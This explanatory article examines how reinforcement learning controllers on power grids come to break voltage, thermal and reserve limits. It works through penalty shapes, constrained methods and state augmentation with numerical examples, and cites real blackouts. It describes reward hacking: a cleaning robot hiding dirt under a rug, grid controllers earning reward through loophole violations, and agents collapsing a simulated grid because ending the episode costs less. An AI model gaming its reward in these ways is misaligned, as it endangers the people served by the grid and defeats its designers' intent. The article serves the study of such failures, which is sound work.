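# Why reinforcement learning controllers break power grid limits in pursuit of reward

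## Grid limits and how a learned controller meets them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more. Researchers are testing such controllers on electrical networks, where they set generator outputs, charge and discharge batteries, regulate voltages and operate switches. One reason for the interest is the number of choices a grid presents. A single substation in a mid-sized test grid can have more than 65,000 possible switch configurations (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025, *RL2Grid*), and existing solvers typically cannot find the best one.

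Some reinforcement learning controllers let voltages or line flows go outside the limits that network operators set, and some of them earn more reward by doing so. This can happen because a simulated grid enforces the laws of physics, but operating limits apply only if someone writes them into the training.

### What physics enforces

Given what every point of a network injects and consumes, the laws of electricity determine the voltages and line flows. Power flow is the calculation that finds them. Engineers usually state voltage per unit (p.u.), as a fraction of its nominal value, so 1.05 p.u. is 5% above nominal. For a feeder that branches like a tree, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, a suite of grid simulations for training controllers, compute the voltage $v_c$ at the far end of a line from the voltage $v_p$ at the near end:

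$$v_c^2 = v_p^2 - 2(rP + xQ) + (r^2 + x^2)\frac{P^2+Q^2}{v_p^2}$$

Here $r$ and $x$ are the line's resistance and reactance, $P$ is the active power flowing towards the far end, and $Q$ is the reactive power, which does no useful work but shifts the voltage. Suppose $v_p$ is 1.00 and $r$ and $x$ are both 0.1. At noon, rooftop solar panels send power back up the line, so $P$ is negative, say −0.6. The voltage at the far end is then about 1.06 p.u. If the solar inverters absorb reactive power, so that $Q$ becomes 0.2, the voltage falls to about 1.04, but the line carries more current and loses roughly a tenth more energy as heat.

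No controller can escape that equation. But 1.06 satisfies it exactly as well as 1.04 does, and only a rule makes one of them acceptable and the other not. *Operating limits* are rules of this sort: bounds that the physics allows a controller to cross and the operator or the grid code forbids. (There is a harder edge too. Under extreme conditions the power flow calculation may not converge on any answer, and *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) counts such cases separately from voltage and line violations.)

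### The limits and what lies beyond them

Grid codes are technical rules that everyone who uses a power network must follow. *Grid codes for renewable powered systems* (Anisie, Nair and colleagues, 2022) explains that system operators and regulators write these codes, and that their legal force comes from the laws that authorise them. Some codes cover how the network is operated, and others cover the equipment that connects to it.

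The European Union's grid code for generators, Regulation 2016/631, requires large generators on Continental Europe's 300 to 400 kV network to be able to stay connected indefinitely at voltages between 0.90 and 1.05 p.u. Between 1.05 and 1.10 p.u., they must be able to stay connected for a period that each transmission operator sets, from 20 to 60 minutes. In Great Britain, the period for that upper band is 15 minutes. The European Commission published a draft replacement for the regulation in July 2026, but the 2016 text was still in force that August, according to BDEW's *Review of the Network Code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), a position paper from the German energy industry.

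Under a companion regulation that binds operators, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), a single violation of an operator's security limits puts a transmission system into the "emergency" state. The regulation leaves operators and network users to agree on voltage ranges below 110 kV, and most of the local feeders on which researchers train controllers run far below that voltage, so studies choose their own bands, such as 0.95 to 1.05, 0.94 to 1.06 or 0.90 to 1.10 p.u. The solar feeder above, at 1.06 p.u., exceeds the first band, is at the upper limit of the second and is well within the third. Violation rates from studies with different bands are therefore not directly comparable.

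Voltage limits protect insulation and appliances. They also keep generators online, because protection equipment disconnects a generator when the voltage strays too far. On 28 April 2025, rising voltage in Spain set off a chain of such disconnections. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, describes the sequence in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Generators supplying 355 MW disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57, followed by 727 MW in Badajoz 19 seconds later and 928 MW across five provinces a second after that. Losing generators that had been absorbing reactive power pushed the voltage up further. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost its alternating-current links to France and Morocco, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E lists among the causes the small gap between Spain's upper limit, 435 kV or 1.0875 p.u., and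 the voltage at which generators disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420 kV.

Lines and transformers have a thermal limit, the largest flow they can carry without overheating. Operators may tolerate a brief overload, but a prolonged one can damage a line permanently or make protection equipment disconnect it, which shifts its flow onto neighbouring lines. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025) describes how two 400 kV lines short-circuited against vegetation about 12 minutes apart. Overcurrent protection then disconnected three more lines, and the voltage collapsed across Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina and part of Croatia.

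A reserve margin, the spare capacity an operator holds against the sudden loss of a generator, is a less visible limit, because a shortfall has no effect until something else fails. On 9 August 2019, Britain's operator was holding 1,000 MW, enough to cover its largest single generator (National Grid ESO, 2020). After a lightning strike, the system lost about 2,100 MW, according to the UK government's *GB Power System* (2019). Frequency falls when generation drops below demand, and it fell from its normal range of 49.5 to 50.5 Hz to 48.8 Hz, where automatic equipment began to disconnect consumers. E3C's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* reports that over 1 million customers were affected. The operator had met the required standard that day. A controller that trims reserves to save money would increase the risk of such disconnections, but on most days the added risk would have no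 visible effect.

### How conventional software handles limits

The standard tool for running a grid cheaply is optimal power flow (OPF), the problem of finding the cheapest settings that respect every operating limit. In the simplified form that Pan and colleagues use for transmission, which leaves out voltage, it reads:

$$\min_{p}\; c^\top p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \textstyle\sum p = \sum d,\quad |f(p,d)| \le \bar f,\quad \underline p \le p \le \bar p$$

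The solver chooses generator outputs $p$ with costs $c$ so that supply equals demand $d$, every line flow $f$ stays within its rating $\bar f$, and every generator stays within its range.

Suppose a town needs 150 MW. A distant plant sells power at £20 per MWh over a line rated at 100 MW, and a local plant charges £60. OPF takes 100 MW from the distant plant and 50 MW from the local one, for £5,000 an hour. Sending 110 MW down the line would cut the bill to £4,600, but OPF excludes that option because it exceeds the line's rating. Engineers call such a limit *binding*, meaning that the best permitted solution is at the limit and exceeding it would lower the cost. If the town needed only 90 MW, the distant plant could supply all of it and the limit would not raise the bill.

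### One training step

A learned controller has no such permitted set by default. For example, in one of the simpler tasks in *PowerZooJax*, the controller manages six flexible loads on a 33-bus distribution feeder (a bus is a node of the network) and makes a decision every half hour of a simulated day.

At each step the policy, a neural network that maps observations to actions, receives 195 numbers, including the bus voltages, the line flows, the demand at each bus and the postponed consumption it still has to make up. It outputs 12 numbers, two for each load, which set how much demand to cut and how much to shift to later. The simulator applies these changes and calculates the power flow. It adds up demand from the ends of the feeder back to the root to get the line flows, then works outwards from the root to get the voltages, and repeats both passes until the voltages stop changing. The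 reward is the negative of the energy lost in the power network. After a batch of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely and the rest less likely. Pan and colleagues run 3 million steps, or 62,500 simulated days, which takes 32 seconds on one workstation.

This loop keeps running when the grid violates a limit. The simulator computes a voltage of 0.93 p.u. the same way as one of 1.00, and the policy learns the difference only if some number in its training reflects it. If energy loss were the only training signal, the solar feeder described earlier would score better at 1.06 p.u. than at 1.04, because holding the voltage down increases losses.

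### Where a limit can enter

Standard reinforcement learning describes a task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later reward count for less. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the largest expected total:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

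A Markov decision process has no obvious place for a voltage band. Its transition probabilities describe the grid's physics, which allows voltages outside the band. Restricting the actions works for device limits, and *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* enforces generator and battery ratings by clipping commands that exceed them. But a bus voltage depends on every device and load, so it can leave its band even when each command is within its own range. A designer can also end the simulated day when a limit is broken, but this discourages violations only through the reward the policy loses for the rest of the day.

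A reward function can combine several goals into a single number, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. In *RL2Grid*, for instance, Marchesini and colleagues add up three weighted terms, for keeping the grid running, for spare capacity on the lines and for economic cost.

The main alternative is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), which keeps violations in a separate account. Each step produces a reward and also a cost $c$, for example the amount by which voltages leave their band. Training then solves

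$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le b,$$

where $J_c$ is the expected total cost and $b$ its ceiling. Pan and colleagues separate the two in every task so that violations "cannot be silently absorbed into the scalar return".

A CMDP like this is weaker than a grid code. Its ceiling applies to an expected total, so a policy may satisfy it with few violations on most days and severe ones on another. Pan and colleagues therefore judge policies by a stricter condition for line overloads and reserves on the transmission network, requiring zero probability of a violation at any step. Marchesini and colleagues think such instantaneous limits describe power systems better, but note that existing algorithms handle cumulative limits more easily.

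The Lagrangian method, the usual way to train under a cumulative ceiling, reintroduces a penalty by subtracting $\lambda(J_c - b)$ from the objective. It raises the weight $\lambda$ while violations exceed the ceiling and lowers it when they do not. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) uses such a multiplier in place of a fixed penalty, so observed violations set the weight and the designer does not have to guess it. Designers may still have to choose how to weigh different kinds of violation against each other. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* adds voltage violations, overloads and failed power flows into one weighted cost, so a policy can trade an overload for a voltage violation and stay within the ceiling.

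### Trade-offs, errors and loopholes

Machine learning researchers use the term *reward hacking*, or specification gaming, when a system earns high reward in a way its designer did not want. Osei (2026) built a minimal example in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated cleaning robot earned reward for every floor cell that did not look dirty to a sensor. It learned to cover dirt with a rug, and after training it came close to the maximum sensor score without carrying any dirt to the bin.

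Grid violations fit this term unevenly, since they arise in three different ways.

A *trade-off violation* occurs when breaking a limit improves the objective by more than the penalty deducts. In the town above, sending 110 MW down the 100 MW line saves £400 an hour. If the reward deducts £100 for the overload, the best policy overloads the line. This can happen only where a limit is binding, so at a demand of 90 MW the policy would gain nothing by it.

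An *error violation* lowers the reward and results from exploration during training, poor learning or conditions new to the policy. For example, a battery controller trained only on cloudy weeks might discharge into a feeder already carrying a lot of solar power, raising the voltage to 1.07 p.u. and incurring a penalty with no offsetting reward.

In a *loophole violation*, the controller earns reward because it breaks a limit. Suppose a network company pays battery owners to relieve overloaded lines. A controller could charge its battery at the busiest hour, overload the line, and then get paid to stop charging.

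The trade-off and the loophole respond differently to a change in the limit. If the limit were redrawn so that the same operating point complied, and nothing else changed, the policy in the town would earn more, because it would keep the £400 without the penalty, whereas the battery owner would earn less, because nobody pays to relieve a line that is within its rating.

Whether a violation can fairly be called "exploitation" is an outside observer's judgement, and it depends on which of these has occurred. The word fits the battery owner's controller reasonably well, but it doesn't fit an error, which earns no reward. A trade-off violation is correct optimisation of the reward as written, so any mistake lies in the £100 figure. None of the three implies intent, because the policy is a function fitted to the reward and contains no information about the grid code beyond what the reward encodes.

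## What a penalty can and cannot do

Whether the town's overload paid off depended on the £100 penalty. A penalty's effect depends on both its size and its shape, meaning how the deduction grows with the violation. Depending on the shape, the most profitable policy may stop exactly at the limit, settle slightly beyond it, or go as far beyond it as the equipment can.

### One solar plant and three penalties

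A solar plant can export up to 4 MW and sells its power at €50 per MWh. The voltage at its connection is 1.00 p.u. with no export and rises by 0.02 p.u. for each MW exported. The operator's limit is 1.05 p.u., which the plant reaches at 2.5 MW. Exporting 2.5 MW earns €125 an hour, while exporting the full 4 MW earns €200 an hour but raises the voltage to 1.08 p.u.

The *shadow price* of a binding limit is the gain in the objective from relaxing that limit by one small unit. Raising the plant's limit by 0.01 p.u. would make room for another 0.5 MW, worth €25 an hour, so the shadow price is €2,500 per hour per p.u. It equals the energy price divided by the voltage rise per MW. If $e$ is the excess over the limit, the plant's hourly reward for any export of 2.5 MW or more is

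$$R(e) = 125 + 2500\,e - \text{penalty}(e), \qquad 0 \le e \le 0.03.$$

A linear penalty deducts $we$, where $w$ is the penalty weight and $e$ is the excess. Each further unit of excess changes the reward by $2500 - w$, however large the excess already is, so the best export is either 2.5 MW, the most that complies, or the full 4 MW. With a weight of 1,000, full export earns €75 more than 2.5 MW and incurs a penalty of only €30, so the controller does better by breaking the limit. With a weight of 5,000, the penalty is €150 and the best export is exactly 2.5 MW. With a weight of 2,500, which equals the shadow price, every export from 2.5 to 4 MW earns €125, so the controller has no incentive to choose the one that complies.

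A quadratic penalty deducts $we^2$. The reward peaks where the slope of the penalty equals the shadow price, $2we = 2500$, so the excess is

$$e = \frac{1250}{w}$$

as long as this is below 0.03 p.u. (for weights under about 41,700 the plant exports everything). At a weight of 100,000 the excess is 0.0125 p.u. The plant exports 3.125 MW, earns €31 more than at the limit and pays back half of it. Ten times the weight cuts the excess to 0.00125 p.u., but no finite weight removes it. A quadratic curve is flat at its starting point, so the first sliver of excess costs almost nothing and earns money at the full rate.

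A designer can correct for this by starting the penalty below the voltage limit. If the same quadratic penalty begins at 1.0375 p.u., the reward is highest at exactly 1.05 p.u. But that margin is right only for this plant at this price.

A fixed charge deducts the same amount for any violation, whether the voltage reaches 1.051 or 1.08 p.u. If breaking the limit is profitable, full export is therefore the most profitable way to do it. Full export brings in €75 an hour more than compliance, so the plant earns more by paying any charge below that amount and by obeying the limit if the charge is higher.

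A fixed charge can also lead a learning algorithm that improves its policy in small steps to break the limit even when compliance earns more. Suppose the charge is €100, so the plant earns €125 at the limit and €100 at full export. A policy that starts at 3.5 MW earns €75, and each additional 0.1 MW adds €5, so small improvements lead it to 4 MW, where it stays. This violation is an error, although a charge of €60 would produce the same voltage of 1.08 p.u. as a trade-off.

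### Prices and uncertainty

If the power price rises to €500 per MWh, the shadow price rises to €25,000. The linear weight of 5,000, which was twice what the plant needed before, is now a fifth of what it needs. Full export earns €750 more than staying within the limit and incurs a penalty of only €150. The table gives the best voltage for several penalties at both prices.

| Penalty | Best voltage at €50 per MWh | Best voltage at €500 per MWh |
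|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight 1,000 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Linear, weight 5,000 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Quadratic, weight 100,000 | 1.0625 | 1.08 |
| Quadratic, weight 1,000,000 | 1.05125 | 1.0625 |
| Fixed charge, €60 an hour | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Fixed charge, €100 an hour | 1.05 | 1.08 |

A single linear penalty weight has to exceed the highest shadow price that will ever occur, so a designer who tunes it on a month of ordinary electricity prices can't be sure it will work during a price spike. Because shadow prices depend on the electricity price, they might also help forecast violations. They depend on the network too. If each MW raised the voltage by only 0.015 p.u., the shadow price at €50 would be about €3,300, because each unit of excess voltage would allow more power to be sold.

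Uncertainty raises the required weight further. Suppose the plant has to set its export before it knows what its neighbours will do, and in one hour out of ten they push the voltage up by 0.01 p.u. To comply in every hour, it can export only 2 MW. Between 2 and 2.5 MW, extra export earns €50 per MW in every hour but adds $0.02w$ per MW to the penalty in only a tenth of them. The weight therefore has to exceed 25,000, which is the shadow price divided by the probability of the bad hour. At a weight of 5,000, the best policy exports 2.5 MW and breaks the limit one hour in ten. If the neighbours interfered only once in a thousand hours, the weight would have to exceed 2.5 million. Reserve margins have the same problem, because they are needed only when generators fail, which is rare.

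### One bad bus among many

The reward has to combine the voltages of a feeder's many buses. Designers commonly average them, which dilutes the penalty. On a 33-bus feeder where only the solar plant's bus is over the limit, averaging divides the linear penalty's weight by 33, so a weight of 5,000 acts like one of about 150. The designer would need a weight of more than 82,500 to hold that bus at 1.05 p.u.

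The voltage reward that Veith, Logemann and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Game*, designed for a controller of reactive power adds a second difficulty. It follows a bell curve around the nominal voltage and averages over $n$ buses:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(v_i-1)^2}{2\times 0.032^2}\right)$$

The reward's shape is meant to express the importance of a band from 0.90 to 1.10 p.u. Before averaging, a bus scores 1 at nominal voltage, about 0.30 at 1.05 and less than 0.01 at 1.10. The curve has no break at the edge of the band. It is steepest at 1.032 p.u., well inside the band, and about 26 times flatter by 1.10. Outside the band, the reward therefore becomes less sensitive to a bus's voltage as the violation gets worse. A bus that goes from 1.10 to 1.12 loses less than 0.01, while one that improves from 1.02 to 1.01 gains 0.13.

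Veith and colleagues partly compensate for this. Their full reward is the mean of three terms: the bell curve over all buses, the bell curve over the buses the controller observes, and the share of the controller's nodes still in service. Their simulator disconnects a bus that breaks the grid code, and a disconnected bus counts as 0 p.u. in the bell curve and as a loss in the service term.

Take a 20-bus network in which the controller observes and controls everything. With all buses at 1.02 p.u. the full reward is 0.88. If the controller could bring 19 of them to 1.01 by sacrificing the last one, the reward would rise to 0.92. With ten buses the same exchange would lower it slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87, because each bus is a larger share of the total. The incentive to give up a bus thus grows with the size of the network, although the physics of a given feeder may not offer such an exchange.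 (Veith and colleagues did see violations when they trained a standard controller on this reward, but they blame exploration.)

### When a collapse costs less than carrying on

Some simulators end the episode when the grid collapses, which can make collapsing the grid more rewarding than keeping it running. Suppose a controller loses 1 unit of reward at every step, however well it does, because lines always waste some energy. With a discount factor of 0.99, losing 1 unit per step forever adds up to $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$. If a collapse brings a single penalty of 50 and no losses afterwards, the best policy collapses the grid immediately. In a finite episode with 48 steps left, continuing loses only 38 and is the better choice, but with 69 or more steps left, collapsing is better.

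*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example outside power systems. An agent starts one step away from an unsafe end state and two steps away from a safe one, and each step carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for any other step, the best policy goes straight there. To prevent this, the penalty for entering it must exceed 2, the total penalty on the safe route. If the agent can get stuck on the way to the safe state, the expected total on that route rises, so the penalty for entering the unsafe state must rise too. *ROSARL* ties the size of a sufficient penalty to the longest expected time that any policy takes to finish and to how much the agent's actions influence where it ends up.

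Another remedy is to keep applying the penalty after the failure. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an unsafe state leads only back to itself and carries a penalty of $C$ at every step from then on. A policy that stays safe earns at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, the return from receiving the lowest ordinary reward forever, so $C$ only has to make failure worse than that. In the example above, any $C$ over about 1.01 is enough.

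Henry and Ernst (2021), in *Gym-ANM*, a framework for building simulated distribution networks, apply the same comparison to grid collapse. At an ordinary step their reward is

$$r_t = -(\Delta E + \lambda \phi), \quad \text{clipped to the range } [-r_{\text{clip}},\, r_{\text{clip}}].$$

$\Delta E$ is the energy lost in lines, in storage and by holding back wind and solar power. $\phi$ adds up how far each bus's voltage is outside its allowed band and how far each line's load exceeds its rating, then multiplies the total by the step length in hours. The penalty therefore grows linearly with the size of the violations, and because it is a sum, buses within their limits do not reduce it. When the power flow calculation finds no solution, the simulator treats the grid as collapsed, deducts $r_{\text{clip}}/(1-\gamma)$ and gives zero reward afterwards.

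In the paper's six-bus example network, $r_{\text{clip}}$ is 100 and $\gamma$ is 0.995, so the penalty for a collapse is 20,000. This equals the discounted total penalty for receiving the worst possible reward at every step forever. A policy can therefore never gain by collapsing the grid, and it does equally well only if every later step would have received the worst possible reward.

That guarantee depends on the clipping, which weakens the penalty for severe violations. The example network uses a $\lambda$ of 1,000 and steps of 15 minutes, so the penalty before clipping is 250 per step for each 1 p.u. of excess. Once the total excess across all buses and lines reaches 0.4 p.u., the reward is at its floor of −100, and further violations add no penalty unless the grid collapses.

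Henry and Ernst write that their reward "does not guarantee that an optimal policy will never violate these constraints". They expect a large $\lambda$ to keep the violations small enough to have a negligible effect in practice, and suggest stricter limits in the simulator as an extra precaution. Holding back 1 p.u. of power for an hour lowers the reward by 1, and overloading a line by 1 p.u. for an hour lowers it by 1,000, which should be far above the shadow price of most line ratings. But even a linear weight above the shadow price rules out violations only if a permitted action exists and the controller can tell what its action will lead to. In Gym-ANM, the simulator can draw the next demand and the available wind and sun after the controller has acted, so the controller can face the same uncertainty as the solar plant did with its neighbours. The six-bus example avoids this because its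 demand and weather repeat every day.

### Problems that no fixed weight solves

In all these cases some penalty weight would have worked, even if it was hard to find, but for some other problems no fixed weight works.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives a short proof. The task is to minimize $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, say 0.5. Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ grows, the answer is the largest permitted $x$, which is $\pi/6$, or 30 degrees, where $\cos x$ is 0.866.

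Now replace the limit by a weighted sum and minimise

$$\cos x + c \sin x.$$

The second derivative, $-\cos x - c \sin x$, is negative throughout the range except possibly at its upper end, so the curve bends downwards and its lowest point must be at one of the two ends. The sum is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is 1, twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is well within the limit, but $\cos x$ is 1 there instead of 0.866. If $c$ is equal to 1, the two ends tie. No value of $c$ puts the minimum at the right answer, and using the shadow price as the weight, 0.577 here, puts it at $\pi/2$.

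The proof applies to penalties like the weighted sum, which penalizes all of $\sin x$, even when it is below the limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalties that apply only to the excess over the limit, as the solar plant's do. A fixed weight does work if the sum is changed to $\cos x + c\,\max(0, \sin x - 0.5)$. The curve falls until $x = \pi/6$ and forms an arch beyond it, so the minimum must be at $\pi/6$ or $\pi/2$. The values there are 0.866 and $0.5c$, so for any $c$ above 1.73 the minimum is at $\pi/6$, the correct answer.

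That threshold is three times the shadow price. A shadow price measures the gain from a small step over the limit, and in this problem a large step gains more per unit than a small one. The same can happen on a grid because optimal power flow in its general form is non-convex, as Henry and Ernst point out. A weight just above the shadow price may stop small violations but still let the controller gain from a large one. Voltage rewards without a threshold, such as the bell curve, are closer to the weighted sum and have no such remedy.

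*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample that involves decisions over time. An agent moves between three places, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must go to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it may stay or return to $R_0$. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each of $R_1$ and $R_2$, and as much of the rest as possible in $R_0$.

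The solution is to toss a coin at every step. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place. No policy can do better, because the two requirements take up two thirds of its time.

A fixed-weight reward for this task gives 1 for a step in $R_0$, $\lambda_1$ for a step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for a step in $R_2$. If both weights are below 1, the best policy returns to $R_0$ as often as it can, which is every second step. That leaves half the time for $R_1$ and $R_2$ together, but the task requires two thirds. If at least one weight is above 1, the best policy goes to whichever of $R_1$ and $R_2$ has the higher weight and stays there, so it never visits the other. If both weights are exactly 1, every step gives the same reward, so the coin-tossing policy is optimal, but so is every wrong policy.

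A fixed penalty can fail to produce the best response when a grid limit tolerates some violation. Suppose the operator let the solar plant exceed 1.05 p.u. in one hour out of ten. The best response is full export in a tenth of the hours and 2.5 MW in the rest. A fixed charge below €75 produces full export all the time, a charge above €75 never produces it, and at exactly €75 the two are tied, so no charge produces full export in just one hour out of ten. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves the general point with a two-state example of the same structure, and concludes that penalties alone are a poor tool when a task permits a non-zero risk.

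### Raising the weight

Where a limit must never be broken, theory supports giving the penalty a very large weight. Massiani and colleagues study systems whose next state is fully determined by the current state and action, and which have a set of failure states to avoid. They prove that if failure always follows within a bounded time once it is unavoidable, then any penalty above some finite size makes every optimal policy avoid failure wherever it can. These policies also earn as much reward as the best policy that obeys the limit, and increasing the penalty further does no harm.

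The penalty weight needed to deter a mistake grows with the delay between the mistake and the failure, because discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. In Henry and Ernst's six-bus network, electric cars overload a line from 18:00 unless the battery has stored energy beforehand. A battery left empty at 13:00 leads to a penalty 20 steps later. With their discount factor of 0.995, that penalty still counts for 90% of its nominal value. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would count for 12%, and the designer would need a weight about eight times as large for the same effect.

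Practical experience also partly supports large penalties. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods found policies that met the constraints and outperformed a well-known constrained algorithm.

However, a large weight can reduce output when outcomes are uncertain, and it does not always bring compliance. A solar plant with a weight of 2.5 million would export 2 MW in every hour because its neighbours interfere in one hour out of ten, giving up €25 an hour compared with exporting 2.5 MW. That loss is justified if the rules require compliance in every hour, but unnecessary if they permit a violation in one hour out of ten. The same problem appears in the cosine example, where every $c$ above 1 satisfies the limit but none gives the best permitted answer. In the three-place example, larger weights do not bring compliance because the agent settles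 in one place and neglects the other.

Large penalties can also make learning harder. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for stepping into lava in a small grid of squares and found that larger penalties slowed training's convergence. Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. The solar plant example helps explain why. With a linear weight of a million, full export costs €30,000 an hour in penalties, while the difference between exporting 2.4 and 2.5 MW is €5. A neural network that has to estimate both amounts on one scale can easily get the €5 wrong.

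A moderate weight avoids these problems only if the designer can find it, which may take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a simple classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights (zero and 19 others spanning six orders of magnitude). The 14 smallest left the probability between 50% and 54%, the next raised it to 75%, and the rest raised it further. They concede that a finer search between the 14th and 15th weights might well have hit 70%. When they shrank a neural network to half its size in another test, they needed seven complete training runs to find an acceptable weight.

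### Adjusting the weight during training

The Lagrangian method replaces the search with a rule that updates the weight after each round of training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(g - \text{limit})\big)$$

where $g$ is the constrained quantity and $\eta$ is a step size. A poor choice of $\eta$ slows the method down or makes it unstable, but does not change which problem it is solving. On the classifier, Ramirez and colleagues hit 70% with 15 of the 20 step sizes they tried, at an accuracy of 84%. The fixed weight that came closest reached 74%.

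The rule works less well on the solar plant, at least in its simplest form. Let $g$ be the voltage itself, let $\eta$ be 20,000, and suppose that the plant finds the best export for the current weight in each round. The weight starts at zero, so the plant exports 4 MW. The voltage is then 0.03 p.u. too high, so the weight rises by 600. After five such rounds the weight is 3,000, which is above the shadow price. The penalty for the voltage rise from each MW is now €60, more than the €50 that the MW earns, so the plant exports nothing. This puts the voltage 0.05 p.u. below the limit, so the weight falls by 1,000 and the plant returns to full export.

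The plant repeats a cycle of eight rounds, five at full export and three at zero, and never settles at 2.5 MW. Over the cycle, its export averages 2.5 MW and its voltage averages exactly 1.05 p.u., so it meets the limit on average but exceeds it, at 1.08 p.u., for five eighths of the time.

The plain rule fails on the cosine problem in the same way. Ramirez and colleagues report that it either oscillates around the answer or gets stuck at one end. They fix this by damping the updates, so that the weight depends on the current violation as well as the accumulated one. This is equivalent to adding a quadratic penalty on the violation, which turns the correct answer from a maximum into a minimum. With enough damping, the method found the correct $x$ at each of the limits they report, from 0.1 to 0.8.

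A different choice of $g$ also stops the cycle on the solar plant. If $g$ is only the excess over 1.05 p.u. and its ceiling is zero, low voltages no longer offset high ones. The weight rises to 3,000 and stays there, and the plant exports 2.5 MW from then on. If the ceiling is instead an average excess of 0.003 p.u., the cycle returns, and the voltage reaches 1.08 p.u. in one round out of ten. The Lagrangian method's results on a grid thus depend heavily on how the designer defines the cost and its ceiling.

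### Random choices

Each of these failures has an exact solution if the policy is allowed to randomise and the limit applies to an average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues rely on a known theorem that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, which means that with the right weights, the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal value. In the tie at $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$, for example, the weights are correct and the right policy is among the optimal ones, but finding it among them is as hard as solving the original problem.

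Randomising can even beat the best permitted single choice. In the cosine problem, a coin toss between $x = 0$ and $x = \pi/2$ gives an average $\sin x$ of 0.5, exactly at the limit, and an average $\cos x$ of 0.5, well below the 0.866 from the best single choice. But $\sin x$ is twice the limit on about half the tosses, so randomising closes the gap for averages by permitting individual violations. A single violation can cause damage if the limit protects something like insulation.

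### Putting the multiplier into the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the switching instead of trying to suppress it. They give the policy the current weights as an input alongside the ordinary state. During training they sample many weights so that the policy learns the best behaviour for each, and after training they keep updating the weights while the policy operates.

In the three-place example, the weight for $R_1$ then tracks how far the agent's time there has fallen short of the requirement. As the shortfall grows, the weight rises above 1, and the agent goes to $R_1$ and stays until it has made up the missing time. The agent doesn't spend the required third of its time in $R_1$ during any single stretch of ten steps, but its average over many stretches is a third.

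They prove that this procedure satisfies every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that the step size limits how close its reward comes to the best possible. In a larger test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met the requirements. An ordinary Lagrangian method that keeps training while it operates can reach the same averages, but it has to relearn its behaviour at every switch. In their example, it took about 8,000 rounds to react after the weight had passed 1, while the debt kept growing.

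Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, show that the reward does not need to change at all. Changing a multiplier changes the reward, and with it every estimate of future reward that the algorithm has made, which complicates any proof about how fast it learns. They add a running total $z$ of past violations to the state instead, and use the fixed reward

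$$\tilde r = r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z'),$$

where $z'$ is the total after the step. The function $\Phi$ is zero while the total is negative, then curves upwards and finally becomes a straight line. A violation costs nothing while the controller is in credit, and costs more as its debt grows, up to a maximum rate.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, the total violation after $T$ steps has a proven bound that grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on the average violation is about ten times smaller over a run a hundred times as long. The impossibility results therefore concern fixed weights on the original state. A fixed reward can solve these problems once the state includes a record of past violations.

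Both guarantees apply to averages, so compliant steps can offset violations. This makes them unsuitable for a voltage limit, since three hours at 1.00 p.u. would offset five at 1.08. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a total that can only grow. It adds up the costs over an episode and applies a penalty once the total exceeds a set threshold. The paper proves that a large enough finite penalty weight keeps the expected total within the threshold, and that an unlimited weight keeps every episode within it. Because such policies can be overcautious, the algorithm lowers the weight by 5% whenever the worst recent episode stayed within the threshold, down to a set minimum.

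A grid code that tolerates no excess has a budget of zero. The memory then has no effect, and the paper's reward reduces to a linear penalty on each step's excess, like the solar plant's, except that the penalty is divided by $\gamma^t$ so that discounting does not shrink later penalties. The paper's finite bound on the weight no longer applies, because its formula divides by the slack in the budget, which is zero. For the solar plant at €50 per MWh, with no uncertainty about its neighbours, any weight above 2,500 is still enough.

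## Experiments that change only the reward

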